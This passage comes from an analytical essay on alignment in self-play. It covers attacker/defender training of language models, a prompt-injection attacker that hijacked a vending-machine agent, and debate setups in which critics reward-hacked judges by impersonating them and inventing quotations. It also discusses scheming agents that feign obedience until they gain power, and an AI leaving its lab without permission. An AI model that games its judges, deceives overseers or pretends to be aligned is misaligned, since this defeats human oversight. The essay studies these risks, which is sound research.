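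The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the minimax-regret policy, by whatever path. When training is imperfect, the result may depend on the order of the levels. Brown and Young found that when two training stages rewarded targets with a feature in common, such as color, agents put less value on the feature introduced in the second stage. Swapping the stages could change their final preferences considerably. Environment design doesn't change the rewarded target in this way, but if an adversary finds its first distinguishing level late in training, the agent's proxy goal might be similarly entrenched.

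Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that comparisons with the optimum can't distinguish beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and an agent earns 0.9. The agent did a lot of good if the return would have been 0.5 without it, but made things worse if the return would have been 0.95. The paper therefore measures a catastrophe by how far performance falls from the return without the agent toward the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences.

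### Could opponents take the place of levels?

To apply the theorem to self-play, we could treat each possible opponent as a level. The agent can see the walls of a maze, but it generally can't see its opponent's policy before the game, so it can't prepare a different reply for each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for hidden levels:

V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε − g

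Here g is the smallest possible worst-case regret minus the smallest possible regret on the deployment mix. When the agent can see the level, both minimums are zero.

Suppose there are three possible opponents in rock-paper-scissors, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The best reply to each scores 1. Any policy's payoffs against the three add up to 0, so its regrets add up to 3, and at least one of them must be 1 or more. Playing each move with equal probability gives a regret of exactly 1 against each opponent, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 1. If the opponent in deployment always plays rock, always playing paper has no regret, which makes g equal to 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent will roughly break even, although it could have won every game. This guarantee is useful, but low exploitability provides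 the same protection.

In other games, minimizing regret can make an agent exploitable, because the worst opponent for regret may be one that plays badly. Suppose an agent can play safe, which always scores 0, or try a gambit, which scores −1 against a sound opponent and 3 against one who blunders. Playing safe has a regret of 3 against the blunderer, while the gambit has a regret of 1 against the sound opponent. The minimax-regret policy tries the gambit ¾ of the time, which limits its regret to ¾ against either. But an opponent who is trying to win has no reason to blunder, and against sound play this policy loses ¾ per game on average. It makes sense to prepare for any maze that might occur because a maze has no interests, but an opponent's interests make some of its possible policies much less likely than others.

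In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) combine the two cases by choosing levels and opponents together, because the best choice of level can depend on the opponent. In their example, pairing the level that has the highest average regret with the opponent that has the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4, but another pair gives 0.6. They also found that ordinary self-play makes regret estimates inaccurate, because the opponent changes after the estimate. Their method therefore keeps frozen past versions of the agent as opponents and stores separate levels for each. In a laser-tag game and a racing game, its agents did better on unfamiliar levels than agents trained with six combinations of earlier methods.

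Samvelyan and colleagues' theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and assumes that opponents play as well as they can against the agent. If training reaches equilibrium and both players can see everything, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium on every level the adversary uses. So regret determines which levels matter, and equilibrium is still the standard for play on each one. They leave open when their method would converge.

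In cooperative games, the agent has a partner instead of an opponent, and an adversary can create regret through sabotage. In the coin-collecting game that Lauffer and colleagues used, ordinary PAIRED earned 0.13 in training, while the version that required partners to be sensible earned 0.93. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) note in *ROTATE* that a policy with zero regret may not exist in cooperative games either. In their example, two agents simultaneously pick one of two objects each and succeed only if they pick different ones. No policy is best both for a partner who always picks the first object and for one who always picks the second.

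Their remedy is to reward the partner generator for regret plus λ times the score the partner could achieve with its own ideal teammate. If the best possible team score is 100 and the worst is 0, setting λ to 3 guarantees that a partner which maximizes this total could score at least 75 with some teammate. Such a partner could still cooperate in the situations its ideal teammate creates and sabotage everyone else, so *ROTATE* applies the same requirement from every state the agents visit in training. In Overcooked and a foraging game, its agents worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier methods did.

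Worst-case return can be a better criterion than regret for choosing partners. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) found that training on worst-case return gave higher average performance than training on worst-case regret. The paper suggests that the best-response estimates used to calculate regret may have been too inaccurate. Worst-case return may also be less harmful with partners than in the mazes if every partner in the training set will cooperate with someone. With either criterion, designers still have to decide which partners the agent should be prepared for.

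## What is the base objective when language models are trained against each other?

Language models can also train against each other or against copies of themselves. One model may attack while another defends, or write problems for another to solve. In most of these games, the second player sees the first player's move before responding. This makes it easier to find a base objective for the second player because, like an agent that sees the whole maze, it may have a single policy that is always best.

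### Attack and defense in one network

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around this by disguising their requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one network on attacks it writes itself. The network first receives a seed request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. Acting as the attacker, it rewrites a harmful seed to make the harm harder to recognize, or a harmless seed to make it look suspicious. The same network then receives the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

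A separate judge model, which doesn't learn, labels whether the request and the response were harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns points for a harmless response, and more for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts for the opposite results, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. A few extra rewards, such as one for keeping the seed's meaning, aren't part of this zero-sum game.

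The attacks were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. On WildJailBreak, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests, the defender was 65.5% more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. Both figures are relative improvements, but a later version of the paper gives absolute numbers for a 14-billion-parameter model. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 27% after self-play. The defender trained on fixed attacks resisted those attacks almost perfectly, so it seems to have overfitted to them, like the air hockey agent that trained against only one opponent.

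The defender has a fairly clear base objective. The judge scores only the rewritten request and the response, so the best response to a given request is the same whichever attacker wrote the request. A policy that gives the highest-scoring response to every request is optimal against every attacker. The attacker has no such policy, because the best attack depends on the defender's current weaknesses.

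### What the safety guarantee leaves open

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler game, in which a refusal always scores 0 and an unsafe response scores less than 0. If play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible request. The defender can score 0 by always refusing, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least 0. If some request produced an unsafe response, the attacker could push the payoff below 0 by sending only that request. But neither player can gain by changing strategy at an equilibrium, so there can be no such request.

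"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. Nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, and even if it does, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the possible equilibria range from a defender that refuses everything to one that answers every harmless request as well as possible.

For example, suppose the defender scores −1 for answering a harmful request, ½ for answering a harmless one, and 0 for refusing. In one equilibrium, the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses them all. The defender's policy could be to refuse only harmful requests or to refuse everything. Both policies are in equilibrium with this attacker, who would lose by sending a harmless request to the first defender and gain nothing by sending one to the second. Training on harmful requests alone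 therefore can't distinguish the two policies, just as training on mazes with only red doors can't distinguish doors from red things.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that always refusing is also an equilibrium when an attack is spread over several requests. It proposes maximizing helpfulness among the policies that never fail on a harmful request. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best response to every request, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out always refusing in the example, since answering a harmless request scores ½. But the defender can learn this only if training includes some harmless requests. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds serve this purpose fairly well. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which also trained on ordinary conversations, compliance with disguised harmless requests fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%.

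### The goal of a network with opposed roles

La Malfa and colleagues define the defender's objective as J_D(θ), the expected score when a network with parameters θ plays both roles. The attacker's objective is −J_D(θ). The two add up to zero for every network, so their sum can't be the base objective, for the same reason that a network's expected return against its own copy can't be.

As in ordinary self-play, each update instead treats the other role's play as fixed. Let V(a, d) be the defender's average payoff when the attacker has parameters a and the defender has parameters d. If both roles have equal weight, the update direction is

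∇_d V(a, d) − ∇_a V(a, d), evaluated at a = d = θ

This is the self-play gradient of a symmetric game in which two networks play twice and swap roles:

φ(v, w) = V(w, v) − V(v, w)

So the earlier results about self-play apply here. If the payoff is the defender's skill minus the attacker's skill, V(a, d) = D(d) − A(a), then training follows the gradient of D(θ) + A(θ), so the base objective is the network's total skill at defending and attacking. If some attacks work better against some defenders than others, there may be no single function whose gradient training follows.

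La Malfa and colleagues write the update as the sum of the gradients of J_D and −J_D, which is a mistake because that sum is zero. They argue that the two roles' updates "collide" and weaken both roles. This can happen but isn't inevitable, because the network receives different instructions in each role and can learn to behave differently in each.

Their experiments give a better reason for concern. They froze a network and trained two small sets of additional weights, one for each role. Against the original model with 3 billion parameters, the separately trained attacker succeeded 35% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded 18% of the time. With 7 billion parameters, the rates were 24% and 9%. But the defenders didn't show a consistent advantage for separation. The table gives the success rate of WildJailBreak's disguised harmful requests:

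| Parameters | Original model | One network in both roles | Separate weights for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separation helped the smallest model a lot but did slightly worse in the larger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because Self-RedTeam trains all of the network's weights while the alternative adds only a few.

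*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains one network on a weighted mix of the attacker's and defender's rewards. Suppose the two rewards add up to 1 in every game, and the weights are 0.4 for attack and 0.6 for defense. If r is the defender's reward, the weighted total is 0.4(1 − r) + 0.6r = 0.4 + 0.2r. If we take this total as the base objective, it favors a network that writes weak attacks, because they make its own defense easy. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn about a similar outcome, in which a shared network learns to refuse to write attacks. Treating the defender as fixed when updating the attacker removes this incentive, but what the network learns in one role can still affect the other.

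If such a network were a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective couldn't simply be "cause harm" or "prevent harm", since each would lose in one of the roles. "Score well in the assigned role" would work in both, as would two separate goals with the instructions determining which is active. These possibilities would be indistinguishable in training if every training prompt assigns a role, but they might lead to different behavior when a user's prompt assigns no role.

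Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That is a good reason not to deploy the attacker's abilities, but it doesn't establish what the model would do unprompted. Self-RedTeam's benchmark results suggest that the defender's behavior carries over to ordinary harmful requests. No published experiment seems to test whether the attacker's behavior carries over too. One could ask the trained network to write instructions for another AI system as part of an ordinary task, count how often it adds an attack nobody requested, and compare that rate with the rate for a network trained only to defend.

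### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus and colleagues use separate networks for the attacker and defender in their own method, AdvGame, and the game isn't zero-sum. AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker's reward were just the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

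AdvGame also claims that the defender's optimal policy doesn't depend on the attacker, which would give the defender a fixed base objective. This isn't quite true in its game, because the judge knows whether the original seed was harmful, while the defender sees only the rewritten request. Suppose the same rewritten request could come from either kind of seed, and the defender scores 1 for treating it correctly and 0 otherwise. If 30% of these requests come from harmful seeds, the defender should answer and will average 0.7. If the attacker raises that share to 60%, the defender should deflect. The claim holds only if the request itself reveals which treatment is correct. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem in its main game because its judge labels the rewritten request.

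OpenAI has used similar training at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against many defenders that were also learning. Most of its attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or email. Defenders earned their reward by resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing everything wouldn't have been a good strategy.

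With only one defender, attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of methods. Training against several encouraged them to look for each defender's weaknesses. In a smaller controlled run, later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, which is evidence against rock-paper-scissors cycling. This result doesn't rule out cycles involving attackers that training never produced.

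Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. In a later automated test, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-Red mostly supplied harder tasks, much as an adversary can supply harder mazes. GPT-5.6's objective of finishing the user's task without obeying the injected instructions stayed the same.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training environments. In one test, it got an AI agent that ran an office vending machine to change a price, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. The researchers had specified all three goals. The test shows that GPT-Red can pursue assigned goals in new situations, but isn't evidence that GPT-Red has a goal of attacking other systems when nobody asks it to.

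### Debate and judges that learn

In a debate, one model gives an answer, another criticizes it, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The critic is meant to help a weak judge evaluate a stronger model. If the judge is frozen, the payoff for each pair of answer and critique is fixed. The critic sees the answer before responding, so its best critique is the one that most lowers the judge's approval of that answer. The first model's best answer still depends on the critic. The worst-case standard would give the first model a fixed objective by scoring each answer at the lowest approval that any allowed critique can produce.

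*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on mathematics problems. One network both wrote solutions and criticized them, and a weaker frozen model judged them. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The two rewards always add up to 1, so their total can't serve as the base objective either.

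Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising even as its accuracy fell. Eventually almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and it didn't collapse as training continued. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3% accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also paired solvers and critics from different points in training, because the win rate between the current versions could stay steady while both changed. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycling afterward. This result makes it more plausible that training approached a stable standard, though it doesn't show that the critic was close to the best possible critic.

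The instructions mattered less than the reward. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still depended on getting the judge to reject them. It learned the same adversarial behavior as a critic told to argue against every solution. Solvers instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because correct answers usually won. These results show that training can override a goal stated in a prompt, but not whether it would remove a goal that an earlier stage of training had built into the network.

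The critic's reward also differed from what the designers wanted. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's bias toward length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. This is mainly a failure of outer alignment, because the critic learned to do what its reward favored. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes another experiment in which training improved mathematical accuracy but debaters learned to exploit the judge.

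A critic doesn't always help, even before any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found improvements in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs is a small sample, so this is only a hypothesis about when debate works, but it fits the training results.

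If the judge also learns, the payoff itself can change. In prover–verifier games, developers repeatedly train a model to write solutions that a smaller verifier can evaluate. If further training reduces the verifier's acceptance rate for a misleading solution from 80% to 10%, the same solution earns a different reward. In chess, by contrast, a changing opponent may make a move less useful, but checkmate still wins the game.

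A verifier that is still learning can have a fixed target if its training uses correct answers from outside the system. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a problem-setter, a solver and a judge together, starting without outside data. In systems like this, the base objective depends heavily on what the judge is trained on. If the judge learns only from the other models' outputs, all three could converge on a mistaken standard.

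### Models that set their own problems

Self-play can also train reasoning. In *Adversarial Taboo*, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender wins by guessing the word. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to play both roles, using secret words from a list of 50,000. A program rather than a learned judge determined who won. Each round of training used games between frozen copies of the current model. Over three rounds, the models also improved on a range of reasoning tests.

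The training objective was success at the game, but the designers cared more about reasoning. Their results show that these two aims overlapped. The results don't show that the models had acquired the goal of reasoning well, because getting better at the game could have improved reasoning as a side effect.

In other systems, one model writes problems and another solves them. *SPADE* (2026) describes Absolute Zero, in which a single network does both. A computer runs code to check the answers, and the problem-setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate. A problem that the solver gets right 30% of the time gives the problem-setter a reward of 0.7, but the same problem gives only 0.1 once the solver's success rate rises to 90%. The problem-setter's reward for a given problem changes as the solver learns, but the correct answer doesn't, so solving every valid problem is a fixed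 objective for the solver, whatever the problem-setter does.

The two rewards again add up to 1, so training has to reward each role separately. Training one role can also improve the other. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the problem-setter writes an optimization problem along with code that solves it, and the solver has to reconstruct the solution from a description in words, so learning to write valid problems also teaches the shared network to solve them.

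The base objective depends on where the reference answers come from. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system called SPICE that takes questions and reference answers from documents, and another called Agent0 that treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose a solver gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts will usually reward the wrong answer, which makes the solver even more likely to give it. Majority voting can still help when the model is usually right to begin with, but self-agreement is a poor base objective because a solver that always gives the same answer receives full reward whether or not that answer is right.

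Even reliable checking of answers doesn't guarantee useful training problems. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* trained one model to add bugs to programs and then fix them, with automated tests to check the repairs. The model got better at fixing its own bugs but worse at fixing real ones, because the bugs it generated became less realistic. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing behavior going wrong outside training. But the failure looks like a loss of ability rather than goal misgeneralization, since the results don't suggest that the model was competently pursuing some other goal.

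### When preferences form a cycle

Developers also train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The usual method fits a reward function R to these comparisons and then trains the model to earn a high reward. It often assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′))

Here σ is an S-shaped function, as in Elo ratings, and it equals ½ when the two rewards are the same. If people usually prefer one answer to another, the first must therefore have a higher reward. But this can be impossible for a group even when each person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C like this:

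| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A).

We can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward, but it will misrepresent the preferences. If people compare every pair equally often, all three answers get the same reward. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A gets the highest reward, C the next highest and B the lowest, even though people's preferences are the same. A model that maximizes this reward will always answer A, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. An agent's rating in a cyclic game similarly depends on which opponents are most common.

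Nash learning from human feedback instead treats the comparison as a game. Two policies each produce an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, minus ½. The method aims at a Nash equilibrium, which in this example is the equal mix, as in rock-paper-scissors. People prefer the equal mix's answers half the time against any other policy, whereas a policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C.

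This is the worst-case standard again, and it doesn't require each answer to have a fixed reward. Ordinary self-play might still cycle through the three answers. In practice, Nash learning also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model. This penalty can stop the cycling, much as adding ¼x² and ¼y² did in the earlier two-player game, but it also shifts the equilibrium toward the reference model's behavior.

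AdvGame also compares pairs of responses, because language-model judges tend to be better at choosing between two responses than at scoring one. Paulus and colleagues developed one version that assumes Bradley–Terry rewards and another that doesn't. The two training procedures are very similar, so we can't tell from the use of pairwise comparisons alone whether a method assumes that a reward function exists.

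An equilibrium may not be the best way to serve these three people. Choosing at random gives each of them their first choice only a third of the time. If the model knew who was asking, it could always give that person their favorite answer, and there would be no need to combine their preferences into one cyclic ranking.

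## Can the worry about learned goals be stated without a base objective?

People worry about what learned goals might lead a trained system to do once it is in use, and we can describe that without comparing two objectives. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) describes the main danger as a mesa-optimizer that seems to do well in training but afterwards "competently pursues goals which are unintended and unwanted".

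Demski's argument that this could happen doesn't depend much on the base objective either. Training picks out the very few networks that score well, and some of those have unwanted goals, so training may end with one of them. In self-play the score changes with the opponent, but a network with an unwanted goal can still beat the current opponent.

The Breakthrough agent from the experiment proposed earlier trains by self-play with a reward for winning. Suppose it ends up capturing pawns even when it can tell that a capture loses the game. Something has clearly gone wrong, but people who do without a base objective describe the failure in different ways.

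### Comparing behavior with the intended goal

The simplest replacement for the base objective is the intended goal. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures, and his descriptions of them don't mention a training objective. In a benign failure, a system lacks the competence to handle a new situation, and may fail in a way that helps an attacker. In a malign failure, it stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended.

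The Breakthrough agent's designers meant it to win, but it skillfully captures pawns instead, so its failure has the malign form, even if nobody gets hurt. KataGo's losses to the ring attack look benign, since it seems to have evaluated the positions incorrectly. But Christiano acknowledged that the line between malign and benign failures can blur. If a system predicts what people want and then searches hard for the plan that best fits its prediction, a small error in the prediction can make the search work against what they want. Similarly, KataGo's search favors positions that its value head rates highly, including ones it overrates, so a mistaken estimate may steer its play much as a wrong goal would.

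*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in judging a model by whether it always behaves acceptably and whether it earns a high reward on average. In self-play, average reward can't distinguish between agents because each one averages zero against its own copy, so designers would have to choose other opponents. Acceptability doesn't have this problem, because a judge can decide whether the agent's behavior was acceptable whoever the opponent was.

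The intended goal is harder to identify when the game is only a means of building skill. Researchers trained language models on Adversarial Taboo, for example, to improve their reasoning. If the designers of the Breakthrough agent only want it to learn to plan ahead, an agent that seeks captures may have learned this just as well as one that seeks wins, and it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong. The designers could judge the agent in its real job, but then they would discover any problem late. Or they could decide which motives the agent should acquire from the game, regardless of how it plays.

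Even when the intended goal is clear, comparing an agent's behavior with it doesn't show why the agent failed. One agent might capture pawns because a bug rewarded captures, and another because captures usually led to wins. The two would behave alike but need different fixes.

### Ngo's argument about interaction

Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) focuses on motives. It considers developing general intelligence by letting many agents compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world where, as in self-play, they supply each other with challenges of about the right difficulty. If the only reward is for gathering virtual food, agents might get more of it by working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate, or forming coalitions. Researchers would care far more about these skills than about the food. Ngo therefore predicts that the reward function will directly encourage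 very little of the agents' most interesting behavior, and that much of the pressure to develop it will come from other agents.

The same pressure can produce motives. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any match, so training repeatedly reinforces them. Suppose developers then give such an agent a little extra training to be a chief executive, and don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its interest in resources, or it could realize that the best way to get them in the long run is to act like a good chief executive until it has more power. Ngo thinks pretense is more likely, because it takes only one new inference, while losing the motive means undoing what a very long training process reinforced.

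Ngo is explaining how training might give an agent a goal. This differs slightly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with almost any goal would find resources useful, because Bostrom starts with an agent that already has a goal.

The claim that reward explains little seems too strong for existing agents, since Orsula used different rewards to train aggressive and defensive air hockey agents. But opponents can matter a lot too, as they did for Orsula's two agents with identical rewards. Brown and Young's maze experiments provide some evidence that early preferences survive later training, though they weren't designed to detect an agent that was pretending.

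Ngo's account works well when opponents change. Predicting the opponent stays useful in rock-paper-scissors even though no single move does, and in the food-gathering world resources help against nearly any opponent. We should expect agents to acquire motives that stay useful as opponents change, and we can look for these motives without ranking whole policies. But the account gives us no basis for calling such a motive a mistake by the standards of training. Hoarding may have helped in every match, and it becomes a problem only because of the job developers have in mind for the agent.

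### Training agents to obey

Ngo's remedy is to add human instructions to the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that only obedience reliably earns the reward. They needn't resemble real tasks, and some could go against what we would normally want, since the aim is to instill a general motive to obey. They should also clearly come from humans. Ngo suggests that evolution failed to make people pursue genetic fitness directly because the concept was too abstract for them to acquire easily, and hopes that direct instructions would avoid a similar problem.

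One commenter listed ways this could go wrong. An automatic check of whether agents obey "jump" might reward time off the ground, so they would learn to leap off cliffs. Agents might obey only because disobedience means death in the simulation, and stop once they leave it. Any agent could also climb a tree and shout "bring food", so the population would learn to distrust instructions that didn't match the humans' usual format.

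Another commenter objected that the chief executive problem would recur. Agents that already seek survival and resources could learn that following instructions helps them get both, without acquiring any new motive to obey. The commenter added that this "just is the inner alignment problem" and isn't unique to Ngo's proposal.

Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would make a big difference. Obedience training might begin after 20% of all training is done, and training for the chief executive's job only after 99%. Instructions can also directly oppose an agent's existing motives, which is much harder to arrange in an executive's work.

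The point about timing seems reasonable, but the point about conflicting motives works only against short-sighted agents. Suppose throwing away 5 units of food on command brings a reward worth 20 units later. An agent that never parts with food will disobey and lose the reward, so training will discourage its hoarding. An agent that plans ahead will obey whether it values obedience or food, so training won't favor either motive. The method would therefore be least reliable for the agents that worried Ngo most.

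The commenter was right that this is just the inner alignment problem in the case of the obedience training. Obeying earns a reward and disobeying a penalty, whoever the other agents are, so we can compare the rewarded goal with the learned one. The description fits the earlier competition less well, since the agents may have picked up their interest in resources from interactions with no single objective. In the overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger discusses the same failure, agents that obey only to get resources, under outer alignment instead, which there depends on whatever behavior does best in the training environment.

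### Which motives does training select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) examines which motivations produce behavior that causes training to keep them. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the network that affects what the system does. Training selects a pattern by increasing its influence on behavior. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions the system expects to lead to some outcome.

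To estimate how strongly training would select a motive, one draws a causal diagram from the system's actions to the motive's influence after deployment. In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Training favors a motive to pass tests, because passing tests raises the reward and reward increases the influence of the motives that led to it. Training favors a motive to get reward even more strongly, because that motive would also lead the agent to raise the reward model's score. An agent that wants the most paperclips in the long run would also seek reward, because it needs influence after deployment to make them.

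Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of system that could do equally well in training. A fitness-seeker seeks reward or influence for its own sake. A schemer seeks influence as a means to a later goal, such as paperclips. A kludge has a mixture of narrower motives that together happen to earn a high reward. Which of the three emerges also depends on other tendencies, such as a preference for simple solutions, and the result may not be the motive that training favors most.

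Expected return is hard to use in self-play because the network's average score against its own copy stays at zero. This approach avoids that difficulty, since a pattern inside the network still gains influence if it contributes to wins more often than to losses.

But the diagram has to include the opponent, because the agent's motives depend on how recently its opponents changed. Suppose that capture-seeking and win-seeking patterns have equal influence in the Breakthrough agent when its opponents learn to sacrifice pawns. From then on, capture-seeking wins 40% of the time and win-seeking 50%, so each round of training multiplies the influence of capture-seeking relative to win-seeking by 0.8, the ratio of these rates. Capture-seeking still has 39% of the influence after two rounds, but only about 10% after ten.

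A commenter asked how the model applies if systems keep learning after deployment. The reply was to choose a particular time and ask what makes a motive influential at that point, an approach that also works for self-play. But Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model won't help much if each update depends heavily on the patterns that earlier updates left behind, because a single diagram would have to become a very long chain. This is a serious limitation for self-play, where each version of the agent also shapes its next opponent.

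If the model is right, opponents that keep changing should push an agent away from "capture pawns" and toward a more general motive, because narrow motives do worse in new situations. The general motive could be "win", but it could also be "get selected". A footnote in the post says that a motive to gather resources can help a system get selected but isn't optimal alone. This makes sense because an agent that hoards food and never uses it to win will lose to one that uses it.

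*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also from Redwood, warns that such motives are unstable and may change during deployment, for example as copies of a system influence each other. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) concedes that the original model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might be "the dominant cause of AI motivations".

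A selection account also has no standard for which motives are bad. It can predict that an agent will seek captures, but calling this a failure requires a separate judgment about what the designers wanted. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the account's definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behavior. They consider this an advantage, but it means that attributing a motivation to a system is informative only if the motivation predicts something new, much like attributing a behavioral objective to a bottle cap.

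### Turner's case against the comparison

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the comparison between a base objective and a learned goal even when the reward is fixed. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) argues that a reward or loss function is a tool for changing a network and doesn't have to express the goal the network should learn, just as a chisel doesn't have to resemble the statue. For example, giving a dog a treat for lifting its front paws might help a trainer teach it to stand on its hind legs, even though lifting the paws isn't the goal.

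Turner also thinks perfect inner alignment would usually be a bad target. Suppose designers want diamonds and train a system with a procedure that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A system that cares only about the estimate will look for plans that fool the procedure, so the designers would need a procedure that nothing can fool. A system that cares about diamonds would be better.

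Human values seem to fit this picture. A soldier who falls on a grenade to save friends isn't trying to activate the brain's reward circuitry, although past rewards helped shape the soldier's values. Turner counts this as modest evidence against the inner/outer framework, shifting the odds by about a factor of two. Even that may overstate the evidence, because human values are compatible with human values however they arose. Their origin therefore doesn't show that a similar process would give an AI system values we like.

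Hubinger has conceded part of Turner's case. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger says the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was the assumption that designers should first look for a loss function that captures what they want and then train a model to optimize it.

The criticism is stronger in reinforcement learning, where an agent's behavior affects what it learns from next. Turner gives the example of someone who likes candy and refuses ever to see a dentist, so they never have the experiences that might change their mind. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment refers to unlimited data, but it's unclear what data an agent that influences its own data would get. In self-play, the agent's behavior also determines its future opponents.

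Turner's advice is to stop asking whether a reward function is stationary and ask what the actual sequence of rewards does to the network. Self-play poses no special problem for this view. If gₜ is the direction of the update at step t and η is the step size, the final parameters are

θ_T = θ₀ + η(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{T−1})

whether or not the updates follow the gradient of a single function. But the formula only describes a training run after it has happened. To predict the next run, one would need to know how each update affects the network's behavior in new situations. Turner doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of this in time for advanced AI.

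Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, compares the step-by-step view to quantum mechanics, and the view that training maximizes reward to Newtonian mechanics, which is less accurate but easier to use. Turner accepts the simpler view for chess, where the rules define a win exactly, so designers can reward winning without working out what each reward teaches. But the simpler view usually assumes that training raises reward on some fixed set of situations. Training may not do so in a cyclic game, so Turner's criticism is stronger there than in the fixed-reward cases the post mostly discusses.

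One reader accepted the comparison with a chisel but concluded that alignment is harder than Turner thinks, because designers have even less control than they thought if a loss function doesn't determine what a system will value. This seems a fair reply to Turner's optimism, but it doesn't defend the framework that Turner attacks.

Turner also describes how adversarial training could damage a well-aligned system. Suppose an adversary looks for situations in which an AI system would leave its laboratory without permission, and finds one in which the system believes that someone outside is dying. Penalizing the system for going to help might make it care less about people. Turner presents this as a possible drawback of adversarial training, not a reason to avoid it. But calling the change damage requires a view about which values the system should have, so Turner's account still relies on the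 designers' intentions.

### Wrong rewards or wrong generalization?

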